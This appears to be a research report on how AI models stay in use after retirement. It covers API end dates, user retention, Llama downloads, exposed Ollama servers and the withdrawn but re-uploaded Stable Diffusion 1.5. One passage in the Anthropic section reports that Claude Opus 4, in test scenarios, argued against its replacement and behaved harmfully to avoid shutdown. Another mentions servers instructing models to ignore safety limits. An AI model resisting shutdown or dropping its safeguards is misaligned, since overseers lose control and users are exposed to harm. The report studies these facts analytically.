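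Redirection improves safety only if the new model behaves better in the customer's use, and any benefit or harm reaches everyone at once. Nakao and Takemoto found no steady improvement from one Gemini model to the next in their hospital robot tests, so a customer in a sensitive field would have good reason to want a test first. Customers can also choose automatic upgrades in advance. Google offers model names that always point to the newest stable version in a line, while a customer who wants predictable behaviour can name a fixed version.

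### Where a model outlives its end date

A model's official end date applies only to the provider's own service. AWS served Claude Sonnet 4 for four months after Anthropic had stopped. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. It asks interested customers to contact its sales team and does not publish how many have such arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell how much use continues this way.

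Partner clouds can also retire a model earlier than its developer does. Microsoft ended standard deployments of GPT-4o more than nine months before the last versions were due to leave OpenAI's own API. Retirement schedules may also differ between one company's platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked Google why its developer API listed no end date for the model while its cloud platform gave 20 October 2026. Google's December announcement confirmed that the model was still available through the API.

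Fine-tuned models used to last even longer. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, but customers could keep running models they had already fine-tuned from it until 23 October 2026, another 25 months. Most of the fine-tuned models' service life therefore fell after the base model's end date. OpenAI has since closed the gap between the two end dates.

### How long customers stay by choice

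End dates set an upper limit on how long most customers can use a model, but they do not show how many stay that long. The best public evidence comes from *State of AI*, the study of OpenRouter's traffic. It grouped users by the month they first used a model and measured what share of each group was active in later months. It counted users who came back after a break, so a group's share can rise as well as fall.

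Most groups of users who started with a model in the same month shrank quickly, but a few early groups lasted much better. About 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in month five. People who started using GPT-4o mini in its launch month, July 2024, stayed far longer than any later group. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no group that lasted like this. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and then returned, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

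The researchers call the pattern a "glass slipper" effect. In their explanation, a new model is sometimes the first to do a particular job well, and the people who needed that job done build their systems around it and stop looking for alternatives. A simpler explanation also fits the data. People who try a model in its first weeks may be more serious users than those who arrive later, and they might have stayed with any good model. The researchers could not see the text of requests, so they could not check whether the loyal users had found a task that only one model could do.

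The 40% figure is also weak evidence about the use of superseded models, because for most of the period these users were staying with their provider's current model in that line. Month five for the Claude Sonnet 4 group was October 2025, weeks after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. For the Gemini 2.5 Pro group it was November, when Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

It also doesn't show how many users would remain after a year. If people kept leaving at a constant rate, 40% remaining after five months would imply a half-life of about 3.8 months, and 11% would remain at month 12. If instead the users who leave quickly had all gone by month five and the rest had a half-life of 36 months, as in the invented example above, 35% would remain. A shutdown after a year would then affect about three times as many people. The study's main window of 13 months is too short to show which pattern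 better fits models released in mid-2025.

OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may leave a model sooner than a company with a direct contract and a finished product would. The study leaves out private deployments and most use by large companies. Three of its five authors work at OpenRouter and the other two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Both businesses have an interest in how loyal AI customers seem, and the study recommends its retention measure to investors.

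### Price and the cost of switching

Price differences alone do not seem to move many customers. On OpenRouter, models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more on average. This compares different models, so it does not measure how the same customers would respond to a price cut. The researchers also found that the average combines companies that pay high prices for important tasks with hobbyists and some developers who look for the cheapest model that works.

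An expensive old model can keep some customers for a long time, as GPT-4 did. On OpenRouter, it cost about 34 dollars per million tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers bill. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 2 dollars and was used roughly 2,000 times as much. The study suggests that people reserved GPT-4 for their most demanding work. But OpenAI was recommending newer models in its place by 2025, so it seems at least as likely that the remaining use came from old software nobody had updated.

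For users of cheap models, the saving from switching is often too small to matter. Suppose a small business sends 10 million tokens a month to a model and receives 2 million back. This would cost 420 dollars a month at GPT-4's list price, 19 dollars at the 2023 price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2 dollars with GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o. If switching to Luna takes 500 dollars' worth of a developer's time, the GPT-4 customer recovers the cost in about five weeks, while the GPT-3.5 Turbo customer needs more than two years. A cheaper replacement would hardly shorten that time, because the GPT-3.5 Turbo customer can save at most 19 dollars a month.

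Switching can also cause new problems. GPT-6 Luna costs less per token than all four models it replaces, but Digital Matters warns that it reasons before answering by default, which can slow it down, use more tokens and break older website plugins. Many such plugins store the model's name as a setting in a database, so the owner of a site that someone else built in 2024 may not know which model the site uses.

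Sometimes the replacement is worse at the job. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer reports that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that did one task in an app reliably. Gemini 3 Flash gave false answers about 90% of the time on the same task, and Gemini 3.1 cost too much, so the developer had no adequate replacement for the old model. This is one person's account.

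Switching to a newer model is hardest for customers with fine-tuned models. OpenAI plans to stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, so they won't be able to fine-tune a newer OpenAI model in the same way. After the April announcement, one developer wrote in the forum thread that they would rather move to Mistral, Chinese or open models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. This reaction may be unusual, since few of the developers in Kim's sample changed provider. But if it became common, retirements would push some customers towards open models, which nobody can withdraw.

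### What Anthropic keeps after retirement

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It has also promised to preserve model weights. It can keep that promise and still retire models because storing weights costs far less than serving a model. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company.

Anthropic gives four reasons for wanting to reduce the downsides of retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers need old models for comparison. The company also thinks models might have interests that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and resorted to harmful behaviour when it had no better way to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to resist if retirement does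 not mean deletion. It has not published evidence that the promise changes how they behave.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences the model expresses, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a guide to help such users switch models.

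Anthropic gave Claude Opus 3 the most generous treatment, keeping it in the app for paying subscribers and letting others apply to use it through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to approve applications freely. It chose the model for its distinctive character and its interest to researchers. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024, but the announcement does not compare its safety with later models'. Requiring a subscription or an application probably keeps the number of users small, which limits any extra harm.

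Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models. It retired seven more from its API between February and November 2026, and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

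## Llama: open-weight models that outlast their developer's support

Meta could not set a retirement date for Llama, its family of open-weight models, the way OpenAI did for GPT-4o, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep them. It published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. By early 2026 Meta was no longer updating or supporting the models, but they were still by far the most downloaded from any Western developer, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

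### A collapse on OpenRouter but not in downloads

How much an old open model is used depends heavily on where it runs. On the routing service OpenRouter, Llama's share of the tokens sent to the leading open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 took over much of the traffic, reaching a combined 75.6% in June. These figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models.

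Llama's cumulative downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, kept growing, from 323.7 million in September 2025, when the models had already dropped out of OpenRouter's rankings, to 476.0 million in March 2026. About a third of the Llama downloads that Lambert and Brand counted from November 2023 onward came in that last half-year.

Llama could still have had users on OpenRouter when its recorded share was zero, because OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month. Llama's traffic was also split among several versions, so each could miss the top ten even if the family as a whole had many users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter as a poor guide to the wider market, because its users are a limited group and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. Llama was available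 from many other hosts, so OpenRouter's figures probably understate its use.

Even so, Llama fell from more than a third of this traffic to below tenth place in seven months, without Meta withdrawing anything. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily and seem to have moved as soon as they found something better. Switching takes more work for people who run their own copies, and nobody counts them directly.

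### What a download count measures

Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts downloads only from requests for a model's selected "query files", so that a model stored in many pieces is not counted many times. The requests may come from a person, a company's server or a test program that fetches the same model every time it runs.

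As a result, the count overstates some use and understates other use. A software project that runs an automatic test every hour, downloading a small Llama model afresh each time, would add about 720 downloads a month, even though nobody reads the model's answers. A hospital that downloads the same model once and offers it to 5,000 staff would add one. Cloud companies may also keep their own copies, in which case Hugging Face's count misses their customers' use.

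Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but found that downloads correlated strongly with the other usage data available to them. This supports using downloads to compare Chinese and American developers, their main subject, but it is weaker support for using them to measure Llama's use, because Llama's downloads and OpenRouter traffic moved in opposite directions.

Automatic downloads distort download figures most for old models. Longpre and colleagues examined Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that a disproportionate number of raw downloads went to models from before 2023. They attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading these models without meaningfully using them. Their example is OPT-125M, a small Meta model downloaded by the automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models.

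To better estimate real popularity, the researchers counted at most one download per user per day. For many of their results, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old. The second filter suits a study of which developers are gaining popularity, but it makes those results useless for measuring how long models stay in use. It would exclude a hospital still downloading Llama 2 in 2026, along with the test programs.

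The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a several-year-old model that turns text into lists of numbers for search tools to compare. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports about 1.55 billion downloads of it in seven months, or roughly 85 every second, so nearly all of them must be automated. No model published in 2026 reached the top 25 by downloads over the same period. theCUBE Research takes this as a sign that companies have built older, stable models into their products. That is probably true of many companies, but repeated automatic loading would produce the same ranking. Heavy use of an old model is a safety concern only if a newer model would do the same work more safely, and a search model of this kind can't give anyone dangerous advice.

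Another problem is that lifetime totals can only rise, so a model that everyone abandoned in 2024 would keep its full total. Hugging Face has no record of when people delete a model or stop running it, so its data cannot be used to draw a survival curve. The table compares some models of similar size, using the totals that Lambert and Brand recorded on 23 May 2026. The number before the "b" or "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights.

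| Model | Released | Lifetime downloads | Average per month since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | July 2023 | 31.2 million | 0.9 million |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | April 2024 | 42.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 63.0 million | 4.9 million |

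Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has well over twice as many lifetime downloads as Qwen3-8B, a newer rival from Alibaba, but its monthly average is only about 40% higher. The monthly average has its own bias toward newer models. Total downloads of the tracked models grew about sixfold in the year to March 2026, so an older model's average includes more months when downloads were lower overall.

Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, had 20.6 million downloads in its basic form but only 3.9 million in the version Meta trained to follow instructions, which most people who want a working assistant would choose. Very few people could run either version, since the weights alone take up more than 200 gigabytes even after heavy compression. Most of the 20.6 million downloads are therefore more likely to have come from automatic requests than from a large number of users.

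More recent figures are grouped by company. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to Hugging Face, Meta's models had been downloaded 227 million times so far that year and Google's 418 million times. If the count ran to the end of July, Meta's models averaged about 32 million downloads a month. That is at least as fast as Llama's pace over the previous winter, although Meta's total may include non-Llama models such as OPT-125M.

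Totals from different sources are also hard to compare. Alibaba told Fortune that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while theCUBE Research gives about 2 billion over seven months. Alibaba may have counted downloads from other sites.

In August 2026, Interconnects, the newsletter that published the *8 plots* article, opened a public dashboard with daily figures by company and region. It also launched a catalogue of individual models, described in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. The catalogue covers only models released in the previous two years, so it excludes Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models.

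### What runs on exposed servers

A scan of the internet gives more direct evidence of what people keep on their own machines. The security research groups SentinelLABS and Censys searched for computers running Ollama that anyone could reach, and SentinelLABS published the results in *Silent Brothers*. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries.

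Most of these hosts came and went, and the researchers saw 36% only once. A persistent core of about 23,000, or 13%, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. As in the invented example of fast and slow users above, a small, stable group makes up most of the total. But an observation shows only that a server was reachable, and the server may have been idle. A home computer whose internet address changes may also look like several short-lived hosts.

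Llama was the most common model family on these servers, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or the days each host was visible. The scan ran for most of 2025, so Llama ranked first on exposed servers during the same months it fell out of OpenRouter's top ten.

The ranking groups models by family, so it does not show how old they were. Llama's first place could reflect copies of Llama 2 from 2023 or versions that someone had adapted a week before the scan. The name Gemma2 is a little more informative, because Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, about when the scan began. If the label refers to the second generation, many owners still had a superseded model on their machines months later. They may have installed it before Gemma 3 came out or chosen it afterwards.

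Owners also seem to add models without removing old ones. The average number of models on a host rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. Hosts on home and telecom networks tended to have the most models but were less likely to be running one when the researchers checked, so some old models are probably stored but not used.

The scan could not detect machines behind a firewall, where a hospital or bank would normally put them. People who expose a server may be less careful than other owners, or may want to share it, and they could be more or less likely than private owners to run old models. The survey can't be used to estimate how many private machines run an old Llama.

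### Why owners keep old models

Memory is often the first constraint on running a model. Each parameter normally takes 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter, known as quantization, cuts this to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many home computers, but it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. In the Ollama survey, 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations observed, and the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters.

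Llama 4 needs more memory than many owners of a small Llama 3.1 model have, which explains why they did not move to it. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released has 109 billion parameters and needs about 55 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits. No Llama 4 model is among the ten most downloaded in its size class in Lambert and Brand's lists. But Qwen3-8B runs on the same machines as Llama-3.1-8B, so hardware does not explain why owners stay with Llama.

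An API customer may save money by moving to a cheaper model, as GPT-4's users could, but someone who runs an open model pays no fee per request, and pays for the computer and electricity whichever model is on it. The monthly gain *g* from switching therefore has to come from better or faster answers. If the old model already sorts a company's incoming letters well enough, the gain may be close to zero. Even an owner who would benefit can put off switching indefinitely, because the old model has no shutdown date.

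Derivatives, which are models made by adapting an existing one, tie users more firmly to an old base model. A derivative can be a complete model with altered weights or an adapter, a small add-on file that works only with the base model it was trained for. Either way, a user who has paid for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 has to pay again to get the equivalent on Qwen3. Some users may not know that they depend on Llama. DeepSeek built one of its own models on Llama's 70-billion-parameter version, and that derivative had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026.

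People were still making new derivatives of Llama long after better base models had appeared. Meta's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's had grown to 69%. Each new derivative of a Meta model may still create users with a reason to keep it. In a mid-2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as of Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama.

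Most open models do not last like this. Hugging Face (2026) says that engagement with a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But that average includes many models that were hardly used, as about half of those on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Existing users may also keep using a model after engagement falls, since people have little reason to discuss a model that works without trouble.

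Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how long developers would go on adapting a given model. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers gather citations. In their version, the number of fine-tuned models after *t* months is

*c*(*t*) = *e*^(*λ*Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)) − 1.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *λ* sets the final number of derivatives, *μ* sets how soon the growth comes, and *σ* sets how long it takes. With *λ* = 5, for example, a model ends up with about 147 derivatives, and *σ* determines whether nearly all of them appear within a few months or over several years.

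The curve fitted most models reasonably well but gave absurd parameters for some whose popularity had jumped suddenly. It was much worse at forecasting downloads. From the first 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, the researchers forecast 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. The model had 24.8 million by May 2026, 16 months after its release, so the forecast was more than 50 times too high. Early downloads are a poor guide to how much use a model will get later, let alone how long people will keep using it.

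Many owners also have good reasons to prefer a model that stays the same. A company that has tested its own copy of Llama does not have to worry that the provider will replace the model overnight, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. Researchers can repeat an old experiment on the same weights. A clinic can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and the model keeps working if the internet connection fails or the developer goes out of business.

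These benefits extend beyond companies. Hugging Face points out that governments can adapt open models to local data under their own laws and depend less on foreign cloud companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on the phone, with no signal. Even a safer hosted model could not replace it in the field, because it would need a connection.

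### Why fixes do not reach existing copies

The same independence can keep safety improvements from reaching models already in use. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot force anyone to adopt an update.

Such an update protects users only if they hear about it, download the new files, and find or make a compressed version that fits their machine. Those with a fine-tuned model must also repeat the fine-tuning and the tests. Ollama's developers can fix faults in their own program, but updating it does not change the weights of the models it runs. Now that Meta has stopped updating Llama, even users willing to do all this have no new fix to install.

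Many users also got their copy of Llama from someone other than Meta. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing number of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. A correction to Llama would have to pass through each of them, and some may have lost interest in their versions long ago. Taking down the original files would not help either, as the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

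Contacting owners directly is no easier. SentinelLABS could not tell what kind of network 16–19% of the exposed hosts were on, depending on how it classified them. About a third of the hosts were on home or telecom networks, where security teams often have no contractual or legal power to intervene.

Some owners would refuse a fix in any case, because for them weaker safeguards are an advantage of the old model. The researchers found at least 201 hosts, only about 0.1% of the total, whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safety limits. The true number is probably higher, since the scan could detect only instructions that servers revealed.

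A fault in a popular model could also affect many machines at once. Nearly half of the hosts used the same 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, and SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how such compressed models handle certain text could expose a large part of the network. It does not report any such attack, but if one happened, each owner would have to deal with it separately.

The more immediate danger on these servers comes from unrestricted access and has little to do with the age of the models. A stranger can use an unprotected server to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense. Over 48% of the hosts also advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or calling other software, so an intruder might be able to reach the owner's files. Replacing Llama with a newer open-weight model would leave the server unprotected, and a model that is better at using tools could be more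 useful to the intruder. Most of these owners could reduce the risk more by restricting access to the server than by changing the model.

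## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a withdrawn model that stayed in circulation

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. Runway, a company in New York, published it on Hugging Face in October 2022 and removed it in August 2024. Within days, other accounts were offering copies. In November 2025 the most popular copy was still getting more than 2 million downloads a month.

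### A disputed release

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, traces the origins of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). Runway built on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset that Stability AI and Hugging Face had helped to fund.

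Stability AI tried to stop the release almost immediately. The Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote in *Legal issue(s)*, a thread on the model's page, that Stability AI had called the model a leak of its intellectual property and asked for its removal. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

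Some users in the thread suspected that Stability AI had held the model back to make sexual images harder to produce. One predicted that stricter filters in future versions would only lead fewer people to upgrade.

### What researchers found in the training data

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing it with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images that child-protection organisations had already identified. He also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations verified. The researchers did not view the material, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

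Published counts differ because they measure different things. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, reported more than 3,200 suspected images. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the dataset, reports that Thiel found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material. LAION later checked the dataset against about 16 million hashes and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. It calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the check could detect only material its partner organisations already knew about.

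LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out, and published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one left out. A trained model is harder to correct, because nobody can simply delete an image's influence from the weights. Thorn therefore recommends that platforms remove models trained on CSAM until they are rebuilt without it.

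Removing the illegal images from the training data would not have been enough to make the model safe. Thorn explains that a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned from adult sexual content and from ordinary pictures of children. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on both. Its developers used only parts of LAION-5B, so it may have been trained on fewer of the illegal images than Thiel found.

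Thiel called on legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of the model for download, especially those without safeguards. But many people already had the model on their own machines. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero.

### The removal and the copies that followed

Hugging Face hosted the model for another eight months. Its page disappeared on 29 August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Harris and his co-author David Willner believed their questions had prompted the removal, but Runway did not confirm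 this.

Harris and Willner's IEEE Spectrum article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), reports that Hugging Face denied taking the model down. Civitai, another site for sharing image models, kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. Civitai told them that it did not know what data the model had used and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Four months earlier, Civitai had signed child-safety principles that called on companies to limit the distribution of models used to make abuse material.

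By 7 September, nine days after the removal, a community account on Hugging Face had uploaded a replacement. The table compares its monthly downloads with those of Runway's original, using the count from IEEE Spectrum and two saved versions of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page.

| Date | Copy | Downloads in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original | More than 6 million |
| April 2025 | Community re-upload | 3.77 million |
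| November 2025 | Community re-upload | 2.36 million |

The count fell by at least 37% between August 2024 and April 2025, a period that includes the removal. It fell by another 37% over the next seven months, while the re-upload stayed online. The removal therefore seems to have done little to speed up a decline that would probably have happened anyway. But three readings are too few to be sure, and including other copies, which the table leaves out, would make the first fall smaller.

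Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, as they were for Llama. Monthly downloads of the same account's copy of a related model, which fills in missing parts of an image, fell from 3.31 million in April to 476,000 in November. A fall this sharp may mean that one popular program stopped downloading the file automatically.

The filtered download counts from Longpre and colleagues give a better idea of the model's importance. Among models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, the community re-upload ranked second with 2.4% of downloads, behind DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%. Another copy, labelled as an archive, had 1.1%, so the two copies together had a larger share than DeepSeek-R1. These copies of a 2022 model met the one-year age limit because a re-upload gets a new creation date.

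Large companies and software projects also kept versions online. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a conversion for Apple devices, was still available in September 2025, as was OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*. DeepInfra rented out access to the model as *stable-diffusion-v1-5*. In August 2026, Hugging Face still hosted at least one more mirror of Runway's deleted page, and someone had converted the community re-upload for another software library.

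### Why many users kept the older version

Stability AI released a replacement with stronger safeguards, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, about a month after Runway published version 1.5. Meyer (2022) pointed out in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that this was barely three months after the first public version.

The two versions relied on different kinds of protection. The first Stable Diffusion models came with a separate safety checker, a program that examines finished images and blocks those that look sexual. Users quickly learned to turn it off, some for the harmless reason that it also blocked many acceptable images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) describes the checker's false alarm rate as too high for detailed image editing.

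For version 2.0, Stability AI removed sexual content from the training data, so the model learned much less about producing it. Users couldn't undo that by changing a setting. They could still restore the ability through further training, but this takes more effort and skill than switching off a checker. O'Brien and Hadero reported that newer versions had made harmful content much harder to create.

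Many users disliked the change. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of one online community who compared the model to a paintbrush, since nobody restricts what people can paint with one. Emad Mostaque, who then led Stability AI, answered that people could add nudity back through fine-tuning. He said no critic had explained why a published model should include both sexual content and images of children. Users also complained about how the model responded to requests for particular artists' styles, although Stability AI had not specifically removed artists from the data.

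For these users, the gain from switching, *g* in the earlier formula, was negative. Some wanted to make illegal images, while others wanted to paint nudes or found that the new model was worse at their ordinary work. A safer replacement that also removes legitimate uses gives both groups a reason to stay with the old model.

Add-ons made it harder to switch from version 1.5. Longpre and colleagues describe how thousands of volunteers made small files that let Stable Diffusion produce a particular artistic style, character or object. Like Llama's adapters, these files are tied to their base model, so someone with a large collection would have had to replace the files to use version 2.0. The collections also attracted new users, who then had their own reason to keep using version 1.5.

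Hardware requirements matter more for later versions. Without compression, the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 take up about 2 gigabytes, and those of Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, about 7. Version 2.0 was only slightly larger than 1.5, so its hardware requirements can't explain why so many people rejected it.

### What removing the page achieved

Removing the page broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address, and it stopped casual use by people who did not look elsewhere. But another copy was easy to find. In *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a forum thread from July 2025, the user aki0327 asked why the download page showed an error, and another user replied with the address of the community re-upload.

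Such an obstacle probably has the least effect on people who use the model to abuse children. Thorn describes them as highly motivated and often technically skilled, and many would already have had copies. In November 2024, nearly three months after the removal, Thorn reported that derivatives of version 1.5 were still the most popular tools in dark-web communities devoted to making AI-generated child abuse images. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these derivatives by training the model further on adult sexual content. Thorn thinks that building the original model carefully would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists and groups had taken the same care.

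The scale of this misuse is uncertain. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that handles reports of abuse material, examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal, but this figure includes images from every generator. In the communities that Thorn sampled, photorealistic AI-generated images stayed at around 1% of all abuse files. Among AI-generated images, the photorealistic share rose from about 66% in June 2023 to 82.8% in a later sample. Neither organisation has compared misuse before and after Runway removed the model, so the removal's effect on abuse is unknown.

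A removal can also be a signal to other platforms and to companies that build on the model. Runway sent a weak signal because in its statement it called the removal routine housekeeping and did not mention the training data. Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai had followed.

When a platform tightens its rules, users can move to another. When Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

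Platforms could make re-uploading harder by sharing fingerprints of withdrawn models, as they already do for abuse images. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn proposed this in 2023, when nobody was doing it. A platform could then recognise an exact copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 even if it had been renamed. But converting or compressing a model changes an exact fingerprint, so Apple's version would not match Runway's.

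### A licence duty to use the latest version

Under clause 7 of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), users "shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model."

The RAIL Initiative, which promotes licences of this type, says the clause was meant for emergencies. If a model turned out to have a critical fault, users would have to make reasonable efforts to move to a corrected version. The licence itself does not mention emergencies, and it does not define "reasonable efforts" or "latest version".

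The clause probably did not require anyone to adopt version 2.0. Runway had made version 1.5 by further training an earlier Stable Diffusion model, whereas Stability AI trained 2.0 from scratch. If "the Model" means the weights that came with the licence and their direct updates, version 1.5 was the latest version. A user could also argue that reasonable efforts did not include switching to a model that did the job worse.

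The same clause lets the licensor restrict misuse remotely and update the model electronically. Neither power is of much practical use once the model has been downloaded, because the downloaded file has no connection to the licensor.

The duty to update formally applies to anyone who uses the model, from a hobbyist to a hosting company. The licensor is the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, and the copyright notice names Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and other contributors. The licensor could most easily enforce the duty against a company such as DeepInfra, which it could identify and which would have something to lose. Users of derivatives would be harder to pursue, because anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the licence's bans on harmful uses but can change much of the rest, perhaps leaving out the duty to update.

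Even the bans on harmful uses are hard to enforce. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, analysed a closely related licence and could not tell whether the original developer, a later developer or a victim could sue over a breach. A licensor suing over the duty to update would also have to show what it lost because someone used an old version. The RAIL Initiative suggests contacting the user first, then asking the hosting platform to remove the model, and going to court only as a last resort. No one is known to have enforced the duty to update.

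The licence also protects the people who re-uploaded the model. It gives every user an irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model as long as they follow the other terms, so Runway did not cancel anyone else's permission to share it by deleting its own page.

Some users objected that clause 7 might force them to pay for every update, even a worse one. The RAIL Initiative says a revised licence dropped the duty to update for this reason. Stability AI adopted the revised licence for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL, according to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*. Users who moved to version 2.0 therefore had no duty under its licence to move again when a safer model appeared.

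## Windows: what happens after support ends

The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 included an instruction to keep up with new versions. Microsoft instead puts pressure on users of old Windows versions by ending free security fixes. The PC still works after support ends, and its owner can move to a newer version, pay for more fixes if Microsoft sells them, or carry on without any. Many people kept using Windows XP after its support ended on 8 April 2014, and Windows 10 after its support ended on 14 October 2025.

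### How quickly people left

The table gives usage estimates from two companies that analyse web traffic. Net Applications' figures for Windows XP are shares of all desktop computers, while StatCounter's figures for Windows 10 are shares of Windows desktops only.

| | Windows XP | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| About a year before support ended | 38% (April 2013) | 61% (October 2024) |
| Shortly before | 28% (March 2014) | 46% (August 2025) |
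| About a year after | 16% (April 2015) | 25% (October 2026) |
| Three years after | 7% (April 2017) | Not yet known |

The August 2025 figure is from Knight (2025), *Nearly half of all desktop PCs now run Windows 11*. The latest figure is from 十三号胡同 (2026), *Windows 11全球桌面份额达74.20%创历史新高*, an article on the Chinese technology site ZOL. The article does not name StatCounter, but the monthly changes it reports match StatCounter's September figures.

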